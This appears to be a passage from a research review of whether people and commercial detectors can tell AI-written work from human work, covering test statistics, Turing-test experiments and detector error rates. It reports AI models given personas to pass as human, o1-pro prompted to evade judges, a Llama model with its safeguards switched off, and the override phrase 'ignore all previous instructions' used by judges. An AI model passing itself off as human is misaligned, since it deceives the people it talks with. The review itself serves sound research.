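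Measuring sensitivity (d′) separately from bias (c) is especially useful for judging whether training works. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), d′ rose by 0.36, while the shift in c was small and not statistically significant. This suggests that the analysts got better at telling AI-generated images from real ones and didn't just learn to say "AI" more often, which was a risk because the training used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones.

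Both formulas fail if a judge makes no false positives, because z(0) is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could recognize AI teammates, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

The theory can be wrong about a particular judge. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a way to check it, using language models as the judges. The researchers changed the order of the answer options and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Both changes should affect bias but not sensitivity. An ideal judge told 80% instead of 20% would put the odds that any given text is AI-made 16 times higher.

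### Single items or pairs

Golub's judges saw one problem at a time. The organizer can instead show one human item and one AI item together and ask which is which. The judge then compares the two items and doesn't need a threshold, which raises the score even if the judge is no more sensitive. With a sensitivity (d′) of 1, a judge is right about 69% of single items at best and 76% of pairs. The figure for pairs is also the judge's AUROC. Scores of 60% in the two designs are therefore not equivalent.

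Showing judges answers in pairs also introduces biases. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed judges two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and asked either "which is the AI's?" or "which is the human's?" Answering one question correctly also answers the other, yet people's d′ on GPT-5's answers was 0.77 when they looked for the AI and 0.27 when they looked for the human. GPT-4, as a judge, favored whichever answer came first. When asked to find the human's answer, it did worse than chance, with a d′ of −1.11, because it wrongly took longer answers to be human.

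Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier on simple features such as length, typos and punctuation. It classified 92.5% of the pairs with GPT-5 correctly, so the texts contained plenty of information about their source that the human judges failed to use.

### The randomization test

Golub and colleagues analyzed the pooled labels with a randomization test. In this small example, three judges each label the same six problems:

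| Problem | Source | Judges who say "AI" | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Expert | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Expert | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | AI | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | AI | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | AI | 3 | 3 |

The judges get 13 of 18 answers right. To see how surprising that is, the researcher keeps their answers fixed and reassigns the sources. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six problems to call AI-made, and for each one the researcher counts how many of the judges' answers would have been correct. If the two sources are identical, the real assignment is no different from the other 19 and would score among the highest only by luck. Here 3 of the 20 assignments, including the real one, give 13 or more correct answers, so the p-value is 3/20, or 0.15.

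Treating the 18 labels as 18 separate coin flips gives a p-value of 0.048, which many researchers would call significant. But there are only six problems, and if the work on one of them looks like an AI's, all three judges may say so. The randomization test allows for this because it moves each problem's labels together. With hundreds of problems there are too many assignments to list, so Golub and colleagues drew 10,000 at random.

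A test that counts only assignments with at least as many correct answers as the real one would miss judges who are reliably wrong. Jones and Bergen's judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, so anyone who reversed their answers would have been right 73% of the time. To catch such cases, the test also has to check for accuracy far below 50%.

Golub's pooled result has a more serious flaw. In the example, each problem counts as AI-made in half of the 20 assignments, so the average score over all 20 is 9 out of 18, or 50%, however the judges answer. Golub and colleagues report an average of 48.8%.

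The likely cause is the way they combined three groups of judges. Two groups saw the professors' problems with solutions, alongside GPT-5 problems from the long prompt in one case and the short prompt in the other. The third saw professors' and long-prompt problems without solutions. If a problem with its solution and the same problem without it count as two items, there were 450 items, and 180 of them (40%) were human. But about half of what each judge saw was human, because two groups shared the same human problems. If the researchers shuffled the labels across all 450 items, a random assignment would make only about 40% of the judged items human. The judges answered "human" 56% of the time, so on average they would be right about

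0.4 × 0.56 + 0.6 × 0.44 = 48.8%

of the time, exactly the number in the draft.

If so, more than half of the apparent 2.1-point advantage over random labels comes from the judges' tendency to answer "human". Against a 50% baseline, the p-value would be about 0.17 instead of 0.014. The other results fit this explanation. None of the three groups is significant alone (p = 0.105, 0.404 and 0.488), nor are the two long-prompt groups combined (p = 0.14), which had equal numbers of human and AI items. Shuffling the labels separately within each group would bring the random-label average back to 50%.

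The same problem probably affects the 53.4% accuracy of the more confident judgments with solutions. The draft dated February 15, 2026 gives this result a p-value of 0.0006 in the abstract and 0.012 in the conclusion, without explaining the difference. Tested against 50%, the p-value would be about 0.02, much closer to the figure in the conclusion. The result is some evidence that judges noticed a difference, but the researchers tested several subsets, and high-confidence labels were no more accurate than low-confidence ones.

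The classifier does not depend on any of this. Its 70% accuracy on 180 problems is about five standard errors above chance, so the rewritten problems from the two sources almost certainly differ.

### Showing that a difference is small

A test that finds no significant difference does not prove that there is none. One of Golub's judges would need to get at least 26 of 40 problems right for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A judge whose true accuracy is 60% would do so only about a third of the time.

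*Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a proposal that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected, lets an AI pass if judges do not flag it significantly more often than they wrongly flag humans. This rule is a mistake because almost any AI would pass with few enough judges. Jones and Bergen recognized that their own criterion "requires confirming a null result". They added ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that their judges could catch a weak program, and the judges correctly picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time. This shows that their test can detect a large difference, but it might still miss a small one.

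An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter, for example five percentage points, then has to show that the judges' true accuracy lies between 45% and 55%. This takes two one-sided tests, one to reject an accuracy of 55% or more and one to reject 45% or less. In practice, the researcher can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. A study that is too small will fail because its interval is too wide.

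The sample size follows from the width of that interval. With n independent labels, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.5/√n. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the measured accuracy. If the true accuracy is 50%, the measured one will fall within 1.282 standard errors of it 80% of the time. So for an 80% chance of success, the five-point margin must cover 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors:

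n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 857.

A two-point margin would take about 5,350 labels. The number needed for a five-point margin rises to about 1,010 if the judges' true accuracy is 51%, because that is closer to the upper limit.

These numbers apply only if labels by the same judge are independent. If each judge gives 40 labels with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the researcher needs almost three times as many labels. Such correlation mattered little for Golub and colleagues. Their judges' accuracies had a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points, close to the 7.9 that guessing on 40 problems would produce. The small difference also makes it unlikely that a minority of the judges were skilled.

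With 67 judges, the standard error of the average is 8.2/√67, or about 1 point, and the 90% interval runs from about 49.2% to 52.6%. The result would have passed an equivalence test with a five-point margin and failed one with a two-point margin. This is much better evidence that the judges were close to guessing than the lack of a significant result, although nobody set the margin in advance. The conclusion applies only to these judges, since the classifier did far better on the same problems.

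### Can judges tell experts from experts?

The natural control is to run the same test with two groups of experts and no AI, because groups of experts also differ from each other. Professors at Yale may prefer questions about auctions more than professors at Berkeley do, or write longer questions. If judges can tell the two groups apart 60% of the time, then a 60% result for AI against experts is no larger than the difference between groups of experts. The control result could also help set the margin for an equivalence test.

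One difficulty is that judges have some idea of what AI writing looks like but none of what Yale writing looks like. The organizer could first show them labeled examples from both groups, and do the same in the test with AI. Or the organizer could ask judges which item is AI-made, even though none is, and measure how much more often they pick one group's work than the other's.

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, ran something close to the second version while studying another question. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces on remote work, all with access to the same chatbot, and some saw a warning that a detector would check their text. Most pasted in the chatbot's words almost unchanged. Judges then saw one piece from each group and had to say which was "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time. The two groups' texts did not differ on any feature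 Tabach measured.

Tabach gives a p-value of 0.00024, but this treats 1,999 judgments as independent when they covered only 41 pieces. A few pieces that happened to sound human could produce the whole effect. If the pieces' chances of being chosen varied by about ten points, chance differences in the makeup of the groups would typically move the result by about three points. Whether the effect is real or luck, an organizer who gets 54% in a test of AI against experts should not assume the result has anything to do with AI.

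*Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* proposes a more deliberate control. Some panels would contain three people and an AI, others four people, and the judges would know only that each panel has between zero and four AIs. The all-human panels would give the false-positive rate and show whether judges tend to accuse the best writer. Jones and Bergen make a related point about their 73%. Judges comparing two real people might well prefer one of them, so a score away from 50% doesn't necessarily mean that one of the two is a machine.

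A good first step would be to train Golub and colleagues' classifier in the same way to separate Harvard's problems from Yale's, a comparison they do not report. Preconceptions about AI would not affect its results. If it reached 70% there too, GPT-5's problems would be no more unusual, on those nine features, than another department's. But their sample of 90 problems from five universities is too small for this. Comparing two universities would use only about 36 problems, which gives the measured accuracy a margin of error of about 16 points.

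## How well people can tell

Most people do only slightly better than guessing when they try to recognize AI-made text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Some studies tested more than one condition, so the review has 34 estimates of accuracy, each with a 95% confidence interval. Only eight of these intervals lie entirely above 50%: all three for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text. Ramos suggests that voices are easier because synthetic speech still has small flaws in timing and pitch.

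These intervals probably make people look worse at this than they are, because Ramos counted each rater as one trial, no matter how many items that person judged. In a study by Fiedler and Döpke, 63 university lecturers correctly labeled 57% of AI-written excerpts in the style of German theses and 64% of human ones, or about 60% overall. With 63 trials, the interval around 60% includes 50%. If each lecturer judged ten excerpts, 60% of 630 judgments would be clearly above chance unless the lecturers' mistakes were strongly correlated.

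The estimates run from 28% to 100%, and both extremes rest on few raters. In a study by Holyoak, two poetry critics both recognized the AI-written poem, which gives the 100%. If each critic had two poems to choose from, both would be right by guessing one time in four. The 28% is the share of machine translations that 20 university instructors of English as a second language recognized in Alkhofi's test, not their overall accuracy. Someone who answered "human" at random 72% of the time would also recognize 28% of the machine translations, and would be right about half the time overall if half of the translations were human.

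### Experts as judges

Several of the studies in the review used expert work or professional applications, and most of the judges knew the field:

| Work | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 20 surgeons | 54% right |
| Thesis excerpts | 63 lecturers | 57% of AI and 64% of human excerpts right |
| Radiology reports on spine scans | 5 medical professionals | 78% right |
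| Half-marathon training plans | 6 athletes and coaches | 67% right |
| Exam questions on medical imaging | 128 medical students and physicians | Not above chance |
| Personal statements for medical school | 17 admissions readers | 56% right |
| Personal statements for spine surgery fellowships | 8 surgery faculty and fellows | Could not tell |
| Personal statements for physical therapy programs | 2 admissions raters | 97% and 99% right |

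In the studies of personal statements, manuscripts and essays, raters were right 58% of the time on average, weighted by the number of raters. A professional who reads AI-made work without special preparation can be expected to do roughly as well. Long texts and knowledge of the subject do not guarantee success. Jain gave oral and maxillofacial surgeons full-length manuscripts in their own specialty, and they got 54% right.

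Knowledge may have mattered more for the radiology reports. Zanardo and colleagues found that non-specialist readers had more trouble recognizing the AI's reports. But the five readers were a mix of radiologists, residents, a general practitioner and an orthopedic surgeon, so this comparison involves only a few people.

The two physical therapy raters in Goodman and colleagues' study did far better than the other readers of personal statements. A score of 99% requires judging dozens of statements, so luck can't explain their scores. A larger number of statements makes each rater's score more precise, but two raters are too few to show how many other admissions readers could do the same. Ramos's method ignores the number of statements. For two raters who are nearly always right, it gives an interval that starts at about 34%, so this result does not count among the eight above chance.

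Small samples also affect what researchers conclude. Wachholz and colleagues wrote that even professional coaches often cannot recognize an AI-made training plan, although their six raters were right 67% of the time. Six raters could score that well by luck, but their result isn't evidence that coaches can't recognize AI-made plans.

### Judges who can ask questions

A judge who can ask questions has an advantage over a reader, but can still mistake an AI for a person. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests, 284 people played 1,023 games. Judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games when it was given a persona that used slang. They mistook GPT-4o, which had no such persona, for the human 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA (23%).

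The judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did this, and they may have been better at judging anyway.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objected that tests like this are too short and simple to show that a model has humanlike intelligence. Jones and Bergen later gave 205 new participants from Prolific 15 minutes per game, and the conversations became nearly three times as long. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

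Those scores are lower than in the short games, where judges from Prolific took GPT-4.5 for the human 76% of the time. But OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the long games differed in the model used as well as the time allowed. Llama played in both experiments, so its scores are easier to compare. Its score among Prolific judges fell from 65% to 56%, which suggests that extra time helps judges a little. If the three systems played about equally many of the 396 long games, though, a drop of nine points could easily be due to chance.

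Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried the test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the judges to succeed, partly because models have much less Finnish than English text to learn from. At the end, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each participant also had to answer another judge's questions, and judges asked only about five questions on average. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy is wide, from about 35% to 68% if an undecided judge counts as half right.

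None of these experiments used expert questioners like the Academy members in Feigenbaum's proposal, though Dolan suggests computer scientists as judges for future research. A 2025 study among rock climbers by Segersven and Arminen comes closer. Segersven and Henttonen report that the language model in that study knew climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

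### Six tasks beyond the usual chat

Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard Medical School and its partners tested a wider range of human behavior in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, and 1,916 people judged whether they came from people or AI. The tasks were writing captions, holding conversations, naming the first word that comes to mind, naming the main color in a picture, listing three objects in it, and moving one's eyes across it.

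| Task | Human answers judged correctly | AI answers judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversations | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Main color | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Objects | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The averages are similar, but they do not all show that AI imitates well. For eye movements, the researchers also included trick trials that laid a gaze path over the wrong picture. Judges did no better than guessing on these, so they had little idea what human eye movements should look like, though they caught absurd patterns, such as an eye fixed on one random point, 82% of the time.

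For word associations, judges missed differences that were there to find. They recognized 47% of the AI's answers, while a trained classifier recognized 91%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*

The conversation scores come from people who read finished transcripts. When the laboratory let judges question a person and GPT-3.5 themselves, the judges were right every time. This was partly because some of GPT-3.5's refusals identified it as an AI, and its answers differed in length and timing from those of people typing on phones. The researchers then tried a Llama model with its safeguards switched off. In 188 trials with 28 judges, accuracy was no longer perfect, but it was higher in longer conversations.

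### Seeming more human than people

In all three language tasks, the laboratory's judges labeled more than half of the AI's answers "human". They gave human answers that label even more often, so they were biased toward "human" rather than less accurate than chance. That bias can't explain the 27% accuracy against GPT-4.5, because Jones and Bergen's judges always had to choose between a person and a program. Those judges noticed some difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

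Judges can do worse than chance when they misread a clue. Suppose 60% of an AI's replies contain slang, but only 30% of people's replies do. A judge who takes slang as a sign of a human will be right about 40% of the AI replies and 30% of the human ones, for an accuracy of 35% if there are equal numbers of each. A judge who took slang as a sign of AI would be right 65% of the time.

The Finnish judges made this mistake with colloquial Finnish. In the 23 rounds where they cited it to explain their choice, they always took it as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. ChatGPT's instructions told it to use everyday expressions, incomplete sentences and small hesitations. The human players got no such instructions, and some wrote in a more standard style. According to Segersven and Henttonen, language had consistently been the best clue in earlier experiments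 where people tried to pass as members of another group.

Jones and Bergen's persona also told the model to use slang. The judges' most common reasons for their verdicts concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, and the way the conversation flowed (23%). Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as love or wind on one's face, so they can easily produce another.

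Models may now need less help working out what judges expect. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models could appear humanlike but did much worse without the persona, so they seemed less able to work out how to appear that way. In the Finnish test, however, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona. Segersven and Henttonen told it about the experiment, asked for a suitable prompt, and added only an instruction about the length of each answer.

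A similar mistake could affect judgments of expert work. Ramos notes that in three of the studies, including Jain's with surgical manuscripts, evaluators often mistook AI documents for human work and also considered them better. A judge who expects AI work to be worse will tend to label a good AI manuscript "human" and a clumsy human one "AI". If the AI's manuscripts are better on average, that judge will be right less than half the time.

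### Judges who know what to look for

People who know the right clues can be very accurate. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to label English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. For each of these, the researchers had a model write an article with the same title and subtitle and a similar length. The judges had to explain every decision in a paragraph. They earned $2 an article, or $15 to $30 an hour, which implies that they spent about four to eight minutes on each one, compared with a median of 30 seconds for the judges of the game theory problems.

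Four of the first five judges had rarely or never used language models for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. The fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all four did about as well.

These five frequent users judged 300 articles, half by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Their majority vote was wrong about only one, an article by o1-pro. Individually, they were right 79% to 96% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong about one or two of the 300 articles, so this result is about what one would expect. The majority mistook none of the human articles for AI, but with only 150 of them, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%.

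The judges mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. They knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while people without this experience suspected any fancy word. Sentence structure came next, at 36%. The judges looked for patterns such as "not only ... but also" and examples that always came in threes. They also noticed that human reporters repeat "says", while the models tend to use "notes" or "explains", and that everyone the models quoted spoke the same way. One judge looked at names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

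The judges relied on different clues, so they rarely all made the same mistake. One judge, like the Finnish judges, took contractions and slang as signs of a human. This judge caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of o1-pro's, which were less formal. The other four did as well against o1-pro as against GPT-4o.

Russell and colleagues then paid the judges to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using it. The judge who trusted informal language caught none of these articles, and the others became less confident, but the majority vote was still right about all 60 articles in that batch. Some clues remained. For example, o1-pro now quoted real people but gave them titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than journalists do.

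This is strong evidence that some people could recognize the AI articles of early 2025. It is weaker evidence that practice with AI caused their skill, since the five worked in fields such as editing and copywriting and may have been unusually careful readers before they used a model. Russell and colleagues did not test scientific papers. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models, which may overuse different words and use the name Emily less often.

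### Practice, warnings, length and feedback

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether experience helps people recognize AI. In the Kreiman laboratory's tests, 33 AI experts were better than other people at recognizing AI answers, but no better at recognizing human ones. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that judges did better if they knew more about language models or had played more games. In the later experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. One possible reason is that chatting with a model teaches people less about its writing than editing its text does. The persona may also have hidden the model's habits that frequent users know.

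In a study by Kober, Streit and Wood, 21 women conversed with either an AI or an experimenter. According to Ramos, they correctly identified their partner 52% of the time if nobody had told them it might be an AI, and 85% of the time if they had been told.

The warning may have changed only how readily people said "AI". With a neutral threshold, an accuracy of 85% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1. People without a warning could be just as sensitive but so unsuspicious that they recognized only 4% of the AI partners. If half of the partners were AI, they would then be right 52% of the time. Almost all the other experiments told judges that some of the work came from AI, so their results may overstate how well unsuspecting readers can tell. Once judges know that AI is involved, telling them how common it is may not help. The Kreiman laboratory told some judges that half of the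 answers were human, and those judges did no better than the others.

The laboratory's readers did about as well with transcripts of 24 messages as with transcripts of 48, while judges who asked their own questions improved as the conversation went on. One possible reason the extra length made little difference to readers is that someone who trusts the wrong clue just sees it more often in a longer text.

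Feedback has so far produced modest gains, although a judge who is repeatedly told that the slangy reply came from the AI has reason to stop relying on such clues. In the laboratory's tests, accuracy on eye movements rose from 57.5% to 62% after a short round of practice in which judges were shown the correct answers, but none of the improvements in the six tasks was statistically significant. The intelligence analysts' training increased sensitivity by enough to take a judge from guessing to about 57% accuracy. The frequent users in Russell's experiment received no feedback during the test, but they had spent far longer with AI text than any of these training sessions lasted.

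### Tests of outdated models

Many of these results come from models that had already fallen well behind the best ones. Jain's study, published in March 2026, used ChatGPT-4, and some of the Kreiman laboratory's captioning models were even older. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported the 73% result in March 2025, and OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time the paper appeared in a journal in May 2026.

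Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured this delay in 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. They compared the strongest model each paper tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. They did not separately analyze studies of whether people can recognize AI work, but such studies face the same delays.

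The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the dates of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. The choice of models is clearer, and the most common in early 2026 were GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-4, from 2023. Just over half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

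People do not always do worse against newer models. Four of Russell's five frequent users did as well against o1-pro as against GPT-4o, and GPT-5 fooled fewer of Jones and Bergen's judges than GPT-4.5 had, though in longer games. A new model may imitate people better, or it may have habits that readers have not yet learned to recognize. To find out which, researchers would have to show the same judges work by old and new models, with the same prompts and reading time.

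## How well trained classifiers can tell

Trained classifiers recognize plain AI-written text almost perfectly, which most people can't do. They miss far more AI text when a model rewrites a person's text or imitates a particular author. Companies sell these classifiers as AI detectors, and three of the best known are Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai.

### From predictability to matched examples

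Early detectors measured how predictable a text is to a language model. As the model reads, it gives every possible next word a probability, including the word the writer actually chose. Suppose the four words of a short sentence get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The sentence's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely words. For a text of n words,

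perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If the writer replaces the third word with a rare one that has a probability of 1/2048, the perplexity rises to 16. Language models tend to choose probable words, so their text usually has low perplexity. An early detector would label a text "AI" if its perplexity fell below a threshold. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the simplest version, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities and gives the same ranking as perplexity for texts of any length. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies within a text.

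Pangram trains a neural network on human texts and closely matching AI texts, rather than using perplexity. The matching keeps the network from relying on differences in topic. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the company also searches for difficult human texts and trains the network further on those, which it reports pushes the false-positive rate toward zero. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes it as a neural network trained on human and AI text.

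A trained network is more accurate than a perplexity threshold, but its verdicts are harder to challenge. Pangram's founder has called the system a black box, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. A plagiarism checker can show the passage a student copied, but an AI detector has no such evidence, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, so an accused writer has nothing to check the verdict against.

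### Essays by non-native speakers

People can write predictably too, especially in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the eighth graders' essays as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

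The 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest, so the researchers changed the essays' vocabulary to test whether low perplexity was causing the false positives. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the false-positive rate fell to about 12%, even though the essays now contained AI edits. When they had it simplify the American essays, the rate for those rose from 5% to 57%.

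This is good evidence that those detectors reacted to simple vocabulary, but weaker evidence about non-native writers in general, because the TOEFL essays came from a single Chinese forum and the comparison group were children writing for a different purpose. *Style as a Confound* (2026) notes that higher scores for non-native writing may also reflect subject matter, disciplinary conventions or personal habits. Most of the seven detectors also relied on GPT-2, which was then four years old.

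Schnell contrasts this result with a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, who used perplexity and other linguistic features to build detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school admissions test. Their detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. The two results are compatible, because a detector trained on many essays from the same test can learn what ordinary human answers look like, including those by non-native writers.

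Newer evidence also suggests that the leading commercial detectors don't have a large bias. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and the false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. Turnitin has said that its own detector showed a significant gap only for texts under 300 words. So the 61% applies to the detectors of 2023 and shouldn't be quoted as the error rate of a current one. Other groups have been studied less. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, the evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI is still anecdotal.

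### Current error rates

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas audited three commercial detectors and an older open-source one. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had each of four AI models write a matching set. With the threshold for flagging text as AI set at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the AI ones. The open-source detector, trained on GPT-2's output, flagged 95% of the human passages, which would make it useless in practice.

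Originality.ai wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. Yet its AUROC on that model's novel excerpts was 0.9999, meaning that it scored almost every AI excerpt above almost every human one. It still gave many AI passages scores below 0.5. A detector with a near-perfect AUROC can therefore perform poorly at the threshold its users choose.

Jabarian and Imas report even lower error rates using the best threshold for each genre, but they chose those thresholds with the same passages they used for the test, so these rates are less informative. Pangram's best threshold was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, values that nobody could have guessed beforehand. The detectors did worse on very short texts. Even with thresholds chosen this way, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of restaurant reviews under 50 words, and GPTZero wrongly flagged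 3.3%.

Epoch AI tested the classifier versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT's release. It also tested them on passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote half of these from a basic prompt of a few words and the other half from an instruction to imitate one of the human authors.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
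|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

On the plain passages, the best classifiers make almost no errors, so the total variation distance between the two sources is close to 1. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) likewise found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts. The imitations are more like the test this report began with, because their prompts specified a particular kind of writer. Detectors did worst on science, missing about a quarter. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction.

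### What a flag is worth

None of these rates is the chance that a flagged text really comes from AI, which also depends on the base rate. The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of AI texts caught ÷ false-positive rate).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of a flag. Schnell's detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, so its likelihood ratio is 19. When half the essays come from AI, a flag raises the odds that an essay is AI-written from 1:1 to 19:1, so 95% of flags are right. If only one essay in a hundred comes from AI, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, and only 16% of flags are right.

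Even much better detectors have this problem. GPTZero's average rates in Jabarian and Imas's audit give a likelihood ratio of about 139. If one text in a hundred comes from AI, 58% of GPTZero's flags would be right. Pangram made no false positives on 1,992 human passages at the same threshold, but its actual false positive rate could still be 0.15%. At that rate, 87% of its flags would be right. An auditor needs many thousands of human texts to show that a flag is reliable where AI use is rare.

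The admissions essays show how quickly the base rate of AI use can change. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, even though the program prohibited AI use. Most of those flags must have been right, unless people had started to write like AI on their own, whereas a flag in 2021 would almost certainly have been a mistake. Isley and colleagues think their count is too low, because detectors that rarely flag human text tend to miss some AI text.

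An organizer who only wants to know how common AI text is doesn't have to know which flags are right. If a detector catches a share s of AI texts and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and it flags a share q of the whole pile, then

base rate = (q − f)/(s − f).

In Schnell's example with 10,000 essays, the detector flags 590, or 5.9%. The formula gives (0.059 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 1%, which is the correct share of AI essays. But if the false-positive rate were 5.9% instead of 5%, we would expect 590 flags even if AI had written none of the essays.

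A detector's score doesn't solve this either. As Schnell explains, "98% AI-generated" could be the probability that AI wrote the text, the share of sentences that look AI-written, or a raw score rescaled to look like a percentage. Even a probability depends on the share of AI-written texts in the set the company used to calibrate it.

### What classifiers respond to

A classifier can tell AI models' writing apart almost perfectly without measuring how good the writing is. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one to distinguish answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, using 10,000 answers from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

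To find out how, the researchers removed one kind of information after another and trained a new classifier each time:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as bold type and bullet points | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

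Most of the information that distinguished the models was in their choice of words. ChatGPT used "certainly" and "such as" more often, while Claude used "according to" and "based on". The classifier could still tell the models apart from translations and summaries of their text, so the models must also have differed in what they said.

These differences don't track skill. A classifier for ChatGPT and Claude, two leading models at the time, was right 99.3% of the time. One for the smallest and largest of four Qwen models from the same company was right only 83.4%. The larger Qwen model was ten times the size of the smaller, so if classifiers were picking up on ability, that pair should have been easier to distinguish. Shared training data also makes models harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues trained two different models on the same ChatGPT conversations, accuracy fell from 96.5%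 to 59.8%.

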